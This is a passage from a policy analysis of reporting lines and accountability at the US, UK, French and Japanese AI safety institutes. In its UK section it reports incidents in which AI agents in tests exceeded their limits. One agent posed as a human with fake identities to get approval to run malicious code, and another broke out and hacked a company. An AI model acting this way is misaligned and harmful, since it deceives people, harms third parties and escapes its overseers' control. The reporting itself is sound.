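If the Journal's account is correct, Cairncross meets both of Thompson's tests of individual responsibility, because he helped to cause the halt and could have chosen not to. Lutnick may have agreed to it, objected and been overruled, or failed to object, and each would call for a different judgment. Fall headed the center when the order came and could have protested or asked for it in writing, but was not in a strong position, since the previous director had lasted four days. Kratsios's part is unknown. Several people may thus bear some responsibility for the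 halt, a situation Braham and van Hees call fragmented responsibility. An institutional responsibility gap remains, because neither legislator is known to have obtained an explanation from someone who both made the decision and had to answer for it.

Khanna's position in the minority party made the gap worse, because he could ask for answers but not compel them. The Democrats take control of Congress in January 2027, and a committee with subpoena power could then call Lutnick, Fall and Cairncross together and compare their accounts. Better-defined roles would not have let Khanna compel answers in August, so shared control does not explain all of the silence.

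### The center moves closer to the White House

On October 4 Trump announced a Super Intelligence Force to coordinate the government's efforts to keep America ahead in AI, which he now preferred to call "super intelligence". According to the Hindustan Times' *After White House accord, Trump announces formation of Super Intelligence Force*, the group would report directly to Trump and the chief of staff, Susie Wiles. Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, would lead it with three other officials, none from the Commerce Department: the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, the Pentagon's chief technology officer and the head of the government's personnel office.

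Trump gave the Force a coordinating role, and there is no public evidence that it can appoint the center's head, set the center's budget or approve its reports, so it is not clearly one of the center's superiors. But it brought another set of senior officials into the same policy area. MeriTalk's *Clayton Tapped as Acting National Cyber Director as Davies Awaits Senate Confirmation* reported in November that Clayton, as the Force's chair, had worked closely with the offices of Kratsios and Cairncross, the National Security Council, the NSA, the Treasury and Pentagon research officials, a list that again omits Commerce.

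Eight days after the announcement, CNA carried a report that the White House planned to bring over three senior officials from the center, who would report to Kratsios and Cairncross. In early November, AP cited two former government officials who said that officials at the center had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office, which the two did not name. It is unclear whether this was a weaker form of the October plan, a first step towards it or something separate.

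Congress has more trouble following an informal reporting line than a formal transfer, which would have shown who was in charge. Even without a formal transfer, the White House office would meet Hawkins and colleagues' test for a principal if it could assign work to the center's staff and withdraw it. Commerce would also remain a principal because it still employed them.

The White House replaced Cairncross on November 19, before the matter was settled and during a string of technology outages at federal agencies and large companies. According to a source in the Hindustan Times' *White House Replaces Cybersecurity Official After Tech Outages*, another Wall Street Journal reprint, Trump supported the dismissal because Cairncross lacked the right credentials, and it was one of Stephen Miller's first tasks as the new chief of staff. The article also mentions clashes with other officials and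 with the industry over how closely to oversee AI models. None of these details links the dismissal to the publication halt.

Trump chose Kirsten Davies, the Pentagon's chief information officer, as the next cyber director, but she could not serve in the post until the Senate confirmed her, so Clayton took it on temporarily (Isenstadt and Curi, 2026, *Trump's top intelligence official is also taking charge of cyber policy*). If the authority over the center went with the office, one of the center's co-managers was now also the head of American intelligence and the chair of the Super Intelligence Force. If the authority rested on a personal arrangement between Lutnick and Cairncross, it may have ended in November.

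Clayton's new post also weakened a check in the June order, which requires the NSA director to consult the national cyber director before making a determination. The cyber director's office was outside the intelligence agencies until November. Clayton oversees the NSA as Director of National Intelligence, so the consultation now takes place within one reporting line and is less independent.

The table shows who held the five powers at each stage, as far as public accounts allow.

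| Period | Appoints and dismisses the head | Sets the budget | Gives instructions | Approves publication | Answers to Congress |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nov 2023 to Mar 2026 | Commerce | Congress | Commerce, within White House policy | Commerce, through NIST | Commerce Secretary |
| Apr to May 2026 | Commerce, subject to a reported White House veto | Congress | Commerce, with two White House directors reportedly invited to co-manage | Commerce, with reported White House intervention | Commerce Secretary |
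| Jun to Sep 2026 | Commerce; NIST director is acting head from July | Congress | Commerce and the White House, with no known rule for disagreements | White House officials, at least for some model assessments | Unclear; legislators wrote to both |
| Oct to early Dec 2026 | Commerce formally; NIST director is still acting head | Congress | Commerce formally, a White House office informally | Unclear | Unclear |

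### Independence or influence

People who worry about the move say the White House could politicise the center's findings, or alter or mute them to please the technology industry. Amos Toh of the Brennan Center for Justice, a legal institute, told AP that the administration was treating model safety as a national security matter that calls for secrecy and executive discretion. Toh thought this pushed aside risks to consumers, privacy and civil rights, and that officials should explain such decisions publicly.

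The evidence supports the worry about secrecy better than the worry about industry influence. OpenAI lobbied for a stronger center with more resources, and there is no public evidence that anyone rewrote a finding to suit a company. The omission that Khanna noticed concerned Chinese models, and it is hard to see how hiding their censorship would help American firms. But outsiders would have trouble detecting a softened finding about an American model, because they can't compare the public version with an original that officials hold back.

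Supporters of the move expect the center to gain prominence and perhaps money. A White House official told The Information that problems in coordinating with Commerce showed the need to bring the center's leaders closer to where the White House makes decisions on AI. This official had an interest in blaming Commerce, and the Commerce official who mentioned Lutnick's invitation had an interest in making him look cooperative. Still, judging by both accounts, six months of joint management had not solved the coordination problems.

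The government's handling of Mythos and Fable, another Anthropic model, gives the supporters' argument some weight. Commerce formally imposed export controls on both models, but Transformer describes the decision as the outcome of a struggle among people the president listened to. The center had apparently tested one of the models days before that model went offline, and Fall received a briefing on its capabilities, but the center's evaluations seem to have had little effect. If the White House makes the real decisions, evaluators who work there may have a better chance of being heard.

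The center's staff would not necessarily need to report to the White House, because the center could send its results there while Commerce continued to direct it. Being close to political leaders also did little to protect Cairncross, who lost his job within months of reportedly winning more control over model testing. Kratsios had already told a House hearing in July, before any reported plan to move the center's staff, that the center "can certainly benefit from more resources". In November AP still gave its allocation as $10 million a year.

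### Money, law, politics and shared control

The center's small budget could well explain why its work was less thorough, but it cannot explain why publication stopped in June, since the appropriation had been the same for three years. Transformer noted that the documents OpenAI and Anthropic published with their latest models listed several weaknesses found by the British institute and none found by the American center. A larger staff would probably have found more, although access and working relations with the companies may matter too. Pay may also be part of the reason the director's post stayed empty. Kratsios told the hearing that people with the right skills could easily earn more in the private sector.

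The center has never had legal powers. No company or federal agency has to follow its advice, which helps explain its small part in the decisions on Mythos and Fable. Formal powers are not the whole explanation, however, because the British institute has no regulatory powers either and appears to have more influence within its government. The center also lacked a statute that fixed its duties. A bill before the House, H.R. 9363, would have supplied one, and a broader draft, the Great American AI Act, would have authorised $100 million. As long as no such statute existed, officials could change whom the center reported to without asking Congress.

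The effects of political conflict are harder to separate from those of shared control, because both were present at the same time. The administration's quarrel with Anthropic gave it a motive for removing Burns, but the way the removal happened depended on the center having two superiors. Commerce alone would probably have kept him, and the White House alone would probably never have chosen him if it had checked his record. A single superior might have chosen a better or worse director, but would have been less likely to remove that director after four days.

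The publication halt is weaker evidence against dual reporting. A single superior worried about security could also have ordered it, and might have enforced it more strictly. With only Cairncross in charge, the Kimi K3 assessment might never have appeared. Shared control seems to have added doubt about who had given the order and whom Congress should ask. Lutnick or Cairncross could have avoided even that by signing a public instruction that gave the halt's scope, reason and end date.

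Of the mechanisms that theory predicts, disagreement is the easiest to see in this case: some officials resented Cairncross's growing influence, Bessent wanted more attention to security, and the White House adviser David Sacks warned that overzealous testing would slow the industry. There is little sign of conflicting rewards, and outsiders cannot tell whether Commerce and the White House each left the checking to the other. Neither is known to have caught a failure at the center that the other had missed, although such a success could easily have stayed secret.

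Constitutionally, the center had one superior, the president, who can dismiss the Commerce Secretary, the science adviser and the cyber director, and could have settled their dispute quickly. In this respect, the American case differs from one in which separate governments share an institute. But a president who rarely steps in is of little help to officials who need an answer that week, and nothing in the public record suggests that Trump ever decided who should approve the center's reports. Lutnick, Kratsios and Cairncross could each speak for the president, so the center's staff had no easy way to tell which instruction he would have supported.

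## The United Kingdom: an institute inside a ministry with links to the Prime Minister

For most of its existence, the British institute was part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT). Andy Burnham abolished DSIT on becoming Prime Minister in July 2026 and moved the institute to the Cabinet Office, the department that supports the Prime Minister and coordinates the government. The institute already had informal links to the Prime Minister's office at 10 Downing Street. As in the United States, both a ministry and the leader's office took an interest in the institute, but there is no public sign that they fought over it in Britain.

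### From taskforce to directorate

The Prime Minister and the Technology Secretary jointly announced the original taskforce in April 2023. That November Rishi Sunak, then Prime Minister, launched the institute with a press release titled *Prime Minister launches new AI Safety Institute*, and the Technology Secretary, Michelle Donelan, presented its founding paper to Parliament. Ian Hogarth, the taskforce's chair, became chair of the institute. He may have answered to both politicians, but the founding paper gave no reporting line for the chair or for the chief executive the government was about to recruit.

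The formal position is clearer for later years. The AI Security Institute, as it has been called since 2025, describes itself on its website as a directorate of DSIT. A directorate is an ordinary division of a ministry, with no separate legal identity. Its director answers to more senior officials and through them to the minister.

Even if Hogarth had a direct line to Sunak in 2023, the institute would have had two principals only if Sunak and Donelan had each instructed it separately. A British Prime Minister appoints and dismisses ministers, and can normally direct any part of a ministry by instructing its minister.

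In February 2025 Technology Secretary Peter Kyle announced in a speech that the AI Safety Institute would become the AI Security Institute, and said its scientists were not "deciding what counts as bias or discrimination" (*Remarks made by Technology Secretary Peter Kyle at the Munich Security Conference*). This narrowed the institute's mandate, since its founding paper had listed biased outputs among the things it would probably evaluate. Kyle nevertheless insisted that the institute's work "won't change", in the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*. The ministry also set up a team on criminal misuse to work with the Home Office, the interior ministry. Parliament did not have to approve any of these changes, because no statute defined the institute's purpose.

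### An adviser with two superiors

In August 2025, Jade Leung, the institute's chief technology officer, also became the Prime Minister's AI adviser. Under the terms in *Appointment of Jade Leung as the Prime Minister's AI adviser* (2025), she would report directly to both the Prime Minister and the Technology Secretary in the new role, and would split her time between Downing Street and the institute. This formal dual reporting applied only to Leung, not to the whole institute. As chief technology officer, she presumably still answered to the institute's director.

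A month later, a former chief AI officer of GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency, became the institute's interim director. Transformer mentions both appointments as evidence of the institute's close links with government, but Leung had a continuing duty to the Prime Minister, while the interim director had left GCHQ. A former employer cannot assign work or take it away, so GCHQ was not a principal by Hawkins and colleagues' test. The director's background there may have brought useful contacts and perhaps a stronger habit of secrecy, but it would have created a second reporting line only if GCHQ had still employed the director or controlled a later promotion.

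Leung's case is harder to classify. The announcement gave her two superiors in her role as adviser, but it did not give the Prime Minister's office any right to direct the institute's tests. In practice, her two roles could let the office do so anyway. Suppose Downing Street asked her for a quick test of a model that a company was about to release, and she used her position as the institute's chief technology officer to move three engineers to it from a study of biological weapons. The Prime Minister's office would then have directed the institute's work without the agreement of the director or the Technology Secretary. If she instead took the request to the director, who was free to refuse, Downing Street would have access to the institute but no control over it.

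The two jobs also had different aims. When Leung left them in September 2026, the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, thanked her for building up the institute, establishing AI Growth Zones and securing an AI deal with Ukraine. The same person was promoting AI and helping to run tests that might give reasons for caution. If the institute had found an alarming result, she might have had to choose between telling the Prime Minister at once and waiting for colleagues to check it. Nobody has reported such a conflict, and the arrangement may well have brought findings to the Prime Minister sooner. But without a published rule for handling conflicts, outsiders had to rely on Leung's judgment.

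The link also depended on one person. Leung stepped back from both full-time posts for personal reasons, according to the Cabinet Office's *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026), so the institute and the Prime Minister both lost a senior expert at once. She became vice-chair of the institute and security adviser to a new AI Taskforce, so one person with two posts again connected the institute to Burnham's office. The government promised to appoint a new adviser to the Prime Minister "in due course".

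### The ministry disappears

Burnham divided DSIT's work among several departments. The Cabinet Office's *Machinery of Government changes* (2026) assigns AI strategy, public-sector use of AI and the AI Security Institute to the Cabinet Office. Burnham also created an Office for the Prime Minister and Cabinet, which combines Downing Street with core parts of the Cabinet Office and includes the AI Taskforce. Ollie Ilott, a senior civil servant, leads the taskforce, according to Civil Service World's *Director general appointed to lead AI Taskforce* (2026). The post of Technology Secretary no longer exists, but Narayan, until then a junior minister, gained a seat at cabinet meetings, as ITPro's *AI minister secures cabinet seat as DSIT merged with new business department* reported.

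The move brought the institute closer to the Prime Minister but left unclear who would supervise its daily work. Ball (2026), in *Burnham's First Week Redraws the Map of UK Tech Governance*, reported that the new Downing Street unit would be in charge of the institute. The Cabinet Office describes the taskforce as part of that unit but says only that the institute would move to the Cabinet Office. Ball also questioned how much of the government's scattered AI policy Narayan would oversee day to day.

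Narayan's post is shared between the Cabinet Office and the enlarged business department, according to Raconteur's *Does Burnham’s AI gamble risk UK tech ambition?*. This moves a possible conflict from the institute to its minister. If the business secretary, Jonathan Reynolds, were courting investment from a company whose model had just done badly in the institute's tests, Narayan would have duties on both sides. But because one minister serves both departments, Parliament would know whom to ask about the outcome.

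Hogarth warned that civil servants leave when governments reorganise them at random, which is a particular danger for an institute that competes with AI companies for staff. Chi Onwurah, who chairs the House of Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee, worried that the departments taking over DSIT's work might lack the capacity to give it enough attention (Civil Service World's *Abolishing DSIT risks 'overloading' other departments, committee chair warns* (2026)). On November 30, four months after the move, the institute's website still listed it as part of the abolished ministry. That was probably an oversight, but it would have misled anyone checking who was responsible for the institute.

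### The five powers and the accounting officer

| Power | Until July 2026 | Since July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Appoints and dismisses the head | Apparently DSIT | Apparently the Cabinet Office |
| Sets the budget | DSIT, with money from the Treasury and Parliament | Cabinet Office, with money from the Treasury and Parliament |
| Gives instructions | Technology Secretary, with an informal route for the Prime Minister from 2025 | AI minister and Prime Minister |
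| Approves publication | No clear public rule | No clear public rule, but the Prime Minister has asked for publication at least once |
| Answers to Parliament | Technology Secretary | AI minister, and sometimes the Prime Minister |

In both periods one department held most of the powers, so the institute came close to answering to a single accountable body. Accountability is weakest on publication, because the government promised in the founding paper that the institute would share its findings "as appropriate" but did not specify who would decide what was appropriate.

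Ministers answer to Parliament for policy, but each British department's accounting officer answers personally for how the department spends public money. The accounting officer is normally the permanent secretary, the department's most senior civil servant. The Public Accounts Committee of the House of Commons questions these officers, usually after a report by the National Audit Office, which audits departments on Parliament's behalf.

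Accounting officers must make sure that spending stays within what Parliament has authorised, meets standards of proper conduct, is feasible and gives good value. If a minister insists on spending that fails one of these tests, the officer asks for a written direction. A minister might want the institute to spend £30 million on computers that officials expect to be obsolete within a year. The officer would object, the minister would sign a direction and the purchase would go ahead, but the auditors would learn of it and the committee would know whom to question.

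Under the usual practice, DSIT's permanent secretary would have answered for the institute's spending until the move, and the Cabinet Office's permanent secretary afterwards, although the government named nobody when it announced the change. Written directions are useful because they put a private disagreement into a signed document. Their main limit is that they cover only spending. A minister who told the institute to delay an awkward test report would not be spending anything, so the accounting officer would normally have no reason to ask for a direction. A doubt like the one over who halted the US center's publications could therefore arise in Britain too.

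### When the institute's own tests went wrong

The institute disclosed an incident in August 2026 in which AI agents running on models from Anthropic and OpenAI took unauthorised actions during its own cybersecurity tests. The Indian Express reported that, in the worst case, an agent created fake online identities and posed as a human while seeking approval to run malicious code on a live website.

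Narayan told the newspaper that the actions had failed and that the institute "caught it and stopped it quickly". The institute's own account described "sustained, potentially harmful activity directed at real people and organisations". Both descriptions could be accurate, but a committee might have asked how long the activity lasted before anyone noticed and who had approved a test in which agents could reach real people.

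*Artificial intelligence update* (Narayan, 2026), a written statement to Parliament on September 7, listed the institute among the organisations that had reported such incidents. Members of Parliament cannot immediately question a minister about a written statement. Three days earlier, Onwurah had written to Narayan about a July incident in which OpenAI's agents broke out of their test limits and hacked another company (*AI safety and ARIA governance*, House of Commons, 2026). Onwurah asked whether the rules for reporting incidents were adequate and whether voluntary commitments from AI companies were still enough, and requested answers by September 18. None of the questions was about the institute's own tests.

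The record is mixed by Bovens's standard. The institute disclosed an embarrassing failure, and it was clear which minister had to explain it. But Narayan also had an interest in presenting the failure as a success. The clear reporting line did not guarantee parliamentary scrutiny either, since the most obvious committee to question the minister about the failure asked about other matters in its letter.

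The second half of Onwurah's letter is about people who hold two posts. Matt Clifford, a former AI adviser to the Prime Minister, had taken a lobbying role with Anthropic and intended to remain chair of ARIA, a public agency that funds research. Onwurah called this a clear conflict of interest and asked when the government would require someone to give up a post instead of staying out of certain decisions. Leung's two posts were a much milder case because both served the government, but the same question would have been worth asking about her.

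### A letter to the Prime Minister

On November 29, 2026 the institute's two directors, Henry de Zoete and Nate Burnikell, wrote to Burnham about the growing risks of AI. They addressed the *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (2026) to him rather than to Narayan, which suggests that the institute could now communicate directly with the Prime Minister. The next day Burnham read parts of the letter to the Liaison Committee, made up of the chairs of the Commons committees. LBC's *Burnham warns AI could cause ‘significant harm’ without new rules* reported that the directors believed, though with great uncertainty, that AI's capabilities could advance faster than people's ability to oversee and control them. The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* reported that they also warned that current safety techniques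 had "significant limitations".

According to 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand*, Burnham asked the institute to publish the letter, and it appeared the same day. Committee members and the public could then compare the passages he had chosen with the full text. He also announced a cabinet committee on AI, which he would chair. The person with the most power over the institute received its warning, had it published and faced questions from members of Parliament within two days, whereas nothing comparable happened in the United States after the publication halt.

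The institute's warning served Burnham's political interests, however, because the letter supported his call for international action on AI. A harder case would be a finding that embarrassed the Prime Minister, for instance that a system his government had just bought was unsafe. He could then choose not to ask for publication. Parliament might also find a Prime Minister harder to question than a departmental minister, who has fewer subjects to cover and can appear before a committee more often.

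### A statutory basis that has not arrived

The Labour Party promised in its 2024 manifesto to impose binding rules on the few companies that develop the most powerful models. LabourList's December 2025 opinion piece *AI superintelligence regulation is what we owe voters of this generation* criticized the government for not having introduced a bill and proposed the institute as the regulator. The government had still not introduced one by September 2026, according to Mondaq's *AI Judgment Day On The Horizon, While UK Lawmakers Play Catch Up*, although Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights had called for a bill. Alex Sobel, a Labour member of Parliament, had introduced a bill to prohibit superintelligent AI, but it lacked government support, and such bills rarely pass without it.

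In October Narayan promised to "legislate wherever necessary" and to consider better ways of reporting serious AI incidents. Nuala Polo of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a research organisation, objected in ITPro's *UK's AI minister promises greater safeguards* that the plans contained no new regulatory power, no timetable and no obligation on AI developers. When Burnham set out his plans at the end of November, the legislation he promised was a cybersecurity bill, and at the start of December the institute had no statute of its own.

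Most of this debate has been about the institute's power over companies, not its independence from ministers. A law could let the institute demand access to every new model and still leave the Prime Minister free to suppress the results. A law that protected the director from dismissal and guaranteed a right to publish would do more to clarify whom the institute answers to, even if it gave the institute no power over companies. It would also have made the changes of 2025 and 2026 harder, since Kyle narrowed the institute's mandate in a speech and Burnham moved the institute to another department in his first days in office.

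### "Adequate" accountability and "failing" corrigibility

In *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity*, Rost (2026) compared the British institute with five other arrangements for governing AI, including the EU's AI Act and the American regulation of medical devices. Rost asked six questions about each and rated the answers strong, adequate, strained or failing. The ratings describe the institute before it moved to the Cabinet Office.

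Rost assessed accountability by asking whether the three parts of Bovens's definition (information, debate and consequences) work in practice. "Adequate" means that all three are present and any gaps leave the core function intact. The strengths Rost cited were the institute's published evaluations, its freely available testing software and scrutiny by a parliamentary committee. The weaknesses were that Britain had no effective system for reporting AI incidents and that nobody had to tell Parliament when a company refused access to a model before release.

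The rating seems slightly generous. Rost's evidence is strong on information and reasonable on debate, but includes no example of anyone imposing a consequence on the institute. An event in September 2026 also illustrated one of the weaknesses. The Financial Times reported that Anthropic had withheld its latest model from the institute, and the Liberal Democrat leader, Ed Davey, asked Burnham about the report in the Commons (LBC's *PM acknowledges AI ‘risks’*). Without the newspaper's report, Davey might not have known to ask. Burnham's reported answer was about the risks of AI in general.

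"Corrigibility" means openness to correction. Rost asked whether any outside mechanism has enough authority to correct, constrain or halt the AI systems the institute tests, not whether ministers can correct the institute itself, which they plainly can. Rost chose "failing", meaning that no such mechanism exists, because the institute has no power over the companies, which can also withdraw their cooperation at any time.

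The rating is a fair description of the institute's powers, but it is of little use for judging how well the institute does its job, because the government never asked it to stop releases. The comparison with other cases is also odd. Rost rated the companies' own voluntary commitments as "strained" on corrigibility, one level better, because companies can at least correct their own models. The institute tests models from some of the same companies, and they can still correct those models. Rost acknowledged that the ratings were one analyst's judgment and that others might disagree.

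The two ratings are consistent because they concern different relationships. Parliament can find out a good deal about the institute and question its minister, while the institute has no authority over the companies. A better reporting line could improve Parliament's oversight of the institute but would not give the institute authority over the companies.

### More influence than the US center?

Transformer judges that the British institute has more influence than the US center, partly because the institute works with other agencies, such as the National Cyber Security Centre, and contributes to regulation. Events in late 2026 add to the evidence. In October, the government announced another £120 million for the institute, according to The Straits Times' *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*. Burnham then gave it the job of publishing details of new international standards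 before the next meeting of the G20 group of large economies.

These are signs of attention and trust, which are easier to observe than an effect on decisions. The institute's warnings shaped what Burnham told Parliament, but by early December they had not led to any binding duty on AI developers. The comparison with the US is also uneven, because the British government faced no choice like the American one over Mythos and Fable. Nobody knows whether its institute would have had more effect on such a choice than the US center did.

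Influence over companies is less secure. The Cabinet Office responded to the report about Anthropic by saying that the institute still worked closely with the company and had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its release. WAM's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026) reported that the institute was evaluating the latest models by mid-October, following work with developers and the US government. The institute's access to models therefore seems to have depended partly on the US government, over which neither Narayan nor Burnham had authority.

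Money and staff probably explain much of the institute's technical success. In 2023 the government said it would maintain the taskforce's 2024–25 funding each year for the rest of the decade, provided the need continued, and promised priority access to powerful computers. These commitments made it easier to recruit specialists and plan long projects. The US center had a smaller budget and fewer staff, so it would probably have lagged behind in testing no matter which body it answered to.

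Prime Minister Burnham's fast-growing attention to AI, rather than the institute's resources, seems to explain why he read its letter aloud to a committee. He admitted that he "had to be persuaded" to give an AI minister a seat in the cabinet, and credited Narayan with improving everyone's understanding of AI. Warnings about AI also became harder to ignore after the summer's incidents and a cyberattack on the work and pensions ministry in late November, which Burnham said AI tools had enabled.

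The reporting line may have helped, but the timing does not support attributing the British institute's influence simply to having one clear superior. Transformer made its comparison in July 2026, when Chris Fall still led the US center and Leung still divided her time between the institute and Downing Street. Both bodies had an informal second reporting line then, yet the British institute appears to have had more influence. The most likely difference is that the British ministry and the Prime Minister's office wanted roughly the same things from it. In theory, a second superior does little harm in that situation, at least from disagreement, but it is not yet known what would happen in the British case if the two disagreed.

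## France and Japan: institutes steered by several parts of government

The French and Japanese governments divided control of their institutes from the start, whereas in Washington and London a second superior gained influence informally after the government had set up the institute. In France, two government offices steer an institute made up of four existing organisations. In Japan, a council of ministries and agencies guides an institute inside an agency of the economy ministry.

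### Four French organisations under one name

Clara Chappaz, then the French minister for AI, announced the Institut national pour l'évaluation et la sécurité de l'intelligence artificielle (INESIA) on 31 January 2025, according to InDiplomacy. Campus France's *The French government creates a national institute to assess and secure AIs* (2025) states that INESIA's mission was to bring together the main national specialists, all of which already existed. The government did not create a new legal entity.

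France's institute has four members: the cybersecurity agency ANSSI, the computer science research institute Inria, the testing laboratory LNE, and PEReN, a government unit with expertise in digital platforms. LNE (2025) reports more than 15 years of experience and over 1,500 evaluations of AI systems. A new institute would have needed years to match that experience, or would have had to hire LNE's staff.

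In *Pour une Autorité française de l'IA*, the think tank Institut Montaigne had proposed a single French AI authority that would mainly evaluate the most advanced systems, starting with an evaluation centre in 2024. The government chose a federation instead, which was quicker to announce and took nothing away from the existing bodies.

Two offices lead the federation. The General Secretariat for Defence and National Security (SGDSN) works for the Prime Minister and coordinates security policy between ministries. The Directorate General for Enterprise (DGE), part of the economy ministry, supports French business. Their interests could easily diverge. If an evaluation found a serious weakness in a French company's model, SGDSN might want to warn the rest of the government at once, while DGE might want to give the company time to fix it. There is no public sign of such a dispute so far.

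Each office also has one of the institute's members under it. The government created ANSSI in 2009 under SGDSN's authority, according to the chair of a May 2026 hearing at the Assemblée nationale, the lower house of parliament. PEReN belongs administratively to DGE. Inria and LNE have their own chief executives. So SGDSN can give ANSSI an order through the normal hierarchy, but it has much less direct control over Inria.

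INESIA is not a legal entity, so it cannot employ anyone, and its experts work for its members. SCAI's *Agnes DELABORDE* (2025), a speaker's profile for a conference in Singapore, lists Delaborde under both LNE and INESIA. Delaborde runs LNE's AI evaluation department, with a team of fifteen engineers and researchers. LNE pays these people and decides on their careers, so they have good reason to put LNE's priorities ahead of INESIA's if the two conflict.

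INESIA's funding is also scattered, and a parliamentary committee that wanted to know what the institute costs would have to estimate its share of four separate budgets. LNE names France 2030, a public investment programme, as a source of support for INESIA. According to the Sénat, SGDSN was due to receive €318 million in 2026, €23 million more than the year before, but this also pays for ANSSI's ordinary work and several other services. In October 2026 Inria launched a €13.5 million research programme on evaluating the safety and reliability of AI, which LaLIST's *Lancement du programme Évaluation de l'IA* (2026) describes as Inria's own.

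### A work programme after one year

INESIA's first work programme, which covers 2026 and 2027, appeared about a year after the institute's launch. Its members were active during 2025 but had not yet set out the main lines of their joint work, according to LeMagIT's *Évaluation des risques de l'IA : l'INESIA précise ses missions* (2026).

Both sides of the government spoke publicly about the programme. Anne Le Hénanff, who had succeeded Chappaz and serves under the economy minister, welcomed its adoption in a press release. Nicolas Roche, the head of SGDSN, mentioned it to the defence committee of the National Assembly on 25 March 2026, alongside the national strategies that SGDSN had coordinated in 2025 (Assemblée nationale's *Compte rendu n° 40* (2026)). LeMagIT names SGDSN and DGE as the steering bodies but does not identify who signed the document. The two offices produced a single programme,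 which suggests they had to agree on it first.

It was easier to tell who had made the commitment in the earlier partnership between Inria and LNE, because Bruno Sportisse of Inria and Thomas Grenon of LNE signed it in May 2024 (LNE, 2024).

The programme has eleven projects. Four support regulation, including one to supply evaluation tools to the national authorities (at least 16 of them) that will enforce the EU's AI Act in France. Three concern the most serious risks of advanced AI, the testing of AI agents, and France's place in the international network of AI safety institutes. Others cover open technical competitions and shared computing equipment for tests.

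LeMagIT identifies who is responsible for some of the projects. ANSSI has led SEPIA, a project on the security of AI products, since 2025. It is listing known attacks and defences, and will develop tests for outside auditors to carry out. DGE has to hold a quarterly meeting to keep the members informed about the AI Act. But LeMagIT complained that the most important results had no public deadlines. Without deadlines, a committee has little to measure INESIA's progress against, and nobody can say that it is late.

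In *La stratégie nationale pour l'intelligence artificielle* (2025), the Cour des comptes, France's national audit office, listed INESIA among the initiatives that the government still had to put into practice. It found the governance of AI policy too complex and wanted a new central body, the SGIA, to have authority over it. INESIA could then answer to the SGIA alone if the new body replaced the SGDSN and DGE in steering it, or to all three if they kept their roles.

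INESIA's position was still unclear to outsiders in July 2026, when the French and German governments agreed in Bonn to cooperate more closely on evaluating advanced models. Alliancy's *La France et l'Allemagne coordonnent l'évaluation des modèles d'IA* (2026) lists INESIA, SGDSN and DGE as separate partners, although SGDSN and DGE oversee INESIA. It also calls INESIA the "future" institute, almost eighteen months after its launch. This was probably a mistake, but one that few people would make about the British institute. The joint declaration included no specific projects or funding.

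### Who would answer for a wrong evaluation in France

Responsibility could be divided within a single project. In one of the eleven, ANSSI and PEReN, with help from Viginum, are to build a public library for assessing software that detects AI-generated text, images, audio and video. Viginum, the French service that looks for foreign manipulation of online debate, is under Roche's authority at SGDSN.

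Suppose the library gives a high score to a faulty detector, and a broadcaster relying on that detector rejects a genuine recording of a candidate a week before an election. ANSSI and Viginum answer to SGDSN and through it to the Prime Minister, while PEReN answers through DGE to the economy minister. Roche could say that PEReN had written the faulty part, and Le Hénanff that ANSSI had supplied poor test data. If both were right, each would be responsible for only part of the error, and nobody would be responsible for the decision to publish the score.

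Responsibility for a mistake in SEPIA would be simpler to trace, because one member, ANSSI, leads the project. Parliament could question ANSSI's director general, Vincent Strubel, and then SGDSN. INESIA as a whole has no single accountable principal, but naming a leader for each project provides some of the same accountability and comes close to Thompson's recommendation.

Members of parliament can question several people. The defence committee heard Roche in March 2026 and Strubel in May. Le Hénanff appeared before the economic affairs committee in January (Assemblée nationale's *Compte rendu n° 41* (2026)) and before a committee of inquiry into France's digital dependence in May (Assemblée nationale's *Compte rendu* (2026)). However, the defence committee could examine only SGDSN's half of a problem and the economic affairs committee only DGE's. A joint hearing would avoid this, and the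 committee of inquiry held one when it questioned Le Hénanff together with the minister for public accounts.

The Cour des comptes can also audit both halves. For its AI report, it investigated about twenty organisations and interviewed about fifty people. It must send draft findings to the ministers and heads of the bodies concerned, and it publishes their replies with the final report. But an audit like this takes many months, so it is better suited to examining a pattern of weak work than to dealing with one urgent mistake.

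### Orders that arrive directly

The ordinary hierarchy can move much faster, as it did in August 2026. After thieves stole tax data on at least 678,000 people and businesses, Prime Minister Sébastien Lecornu wrote to the head of SGDSN on a Wednesday to ask for a new unit of ANSSI staff to respond to serious attacks on government systems. He wanted a proposal for its organisation by that Friday, according to Boursorama's *Cyberattaques* (2026), a report by the news agency AFP.

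The comparison with INESIA's one-year wait is partly unfair, because a two-year research plan is not an emergency. It still matters because INESIA's projects depend on staff whose usual superiors can reassign them. The government was creating new cybersecurity posts only slowly in December, as La Lettre's *Cyber : le compte-gouttes des créations de postes* (2026) reported, so ANSSI had few staff to spare. There is no evidence that ANSSI moved anyone from AI evaluation to the new unit, but if it had to choose, it would probably give a letter from the Prime Minister priority over a project with no deadline.

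President Emmanuel Macron invited European researchers and practitioners to a meeting on AI security at his palace on 9 November. Intelligence Online's *Raout élyséen sur la sécurité de l'intelligence artificielle* (2026) described the meeting as a separate initiative, and hosting it does not make INESIA answerable to him.

INESIA would face some of its difficulties even if it answered to a single superior. In Alliancy's *L'Inria doit faire de la recherche de très haut niveau dans l'urgence*, an account of a press conference in late 2026, Sportisse stressed that evaluators need closer relations with the companies that develop the models. Developers may refuse to share information such as a model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves. Sportisse thought evaluators needed scientific credibility and their own tests before developers would see any benefit in talking to them.

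### A Japanese institute with a host and a council

The Japanese government set up its AI Safety Institute on 14 February 2024. The economy ministry's notice, reproduced in the EU-Japan Centre's *Launch of AI Safety Institute*, places it within the Information-technology Promotion Agency (IPA), in collaboration with the Cabinet Office and other ministries. A paper that the Cabinet Office (2024) presented in March attributes the founding to "the Cabinet Office and other ministries" together with research bodies. Each department emphasized its own role, which helps to explain why Araujo and colleagues placed the institute in two different parts of the government.

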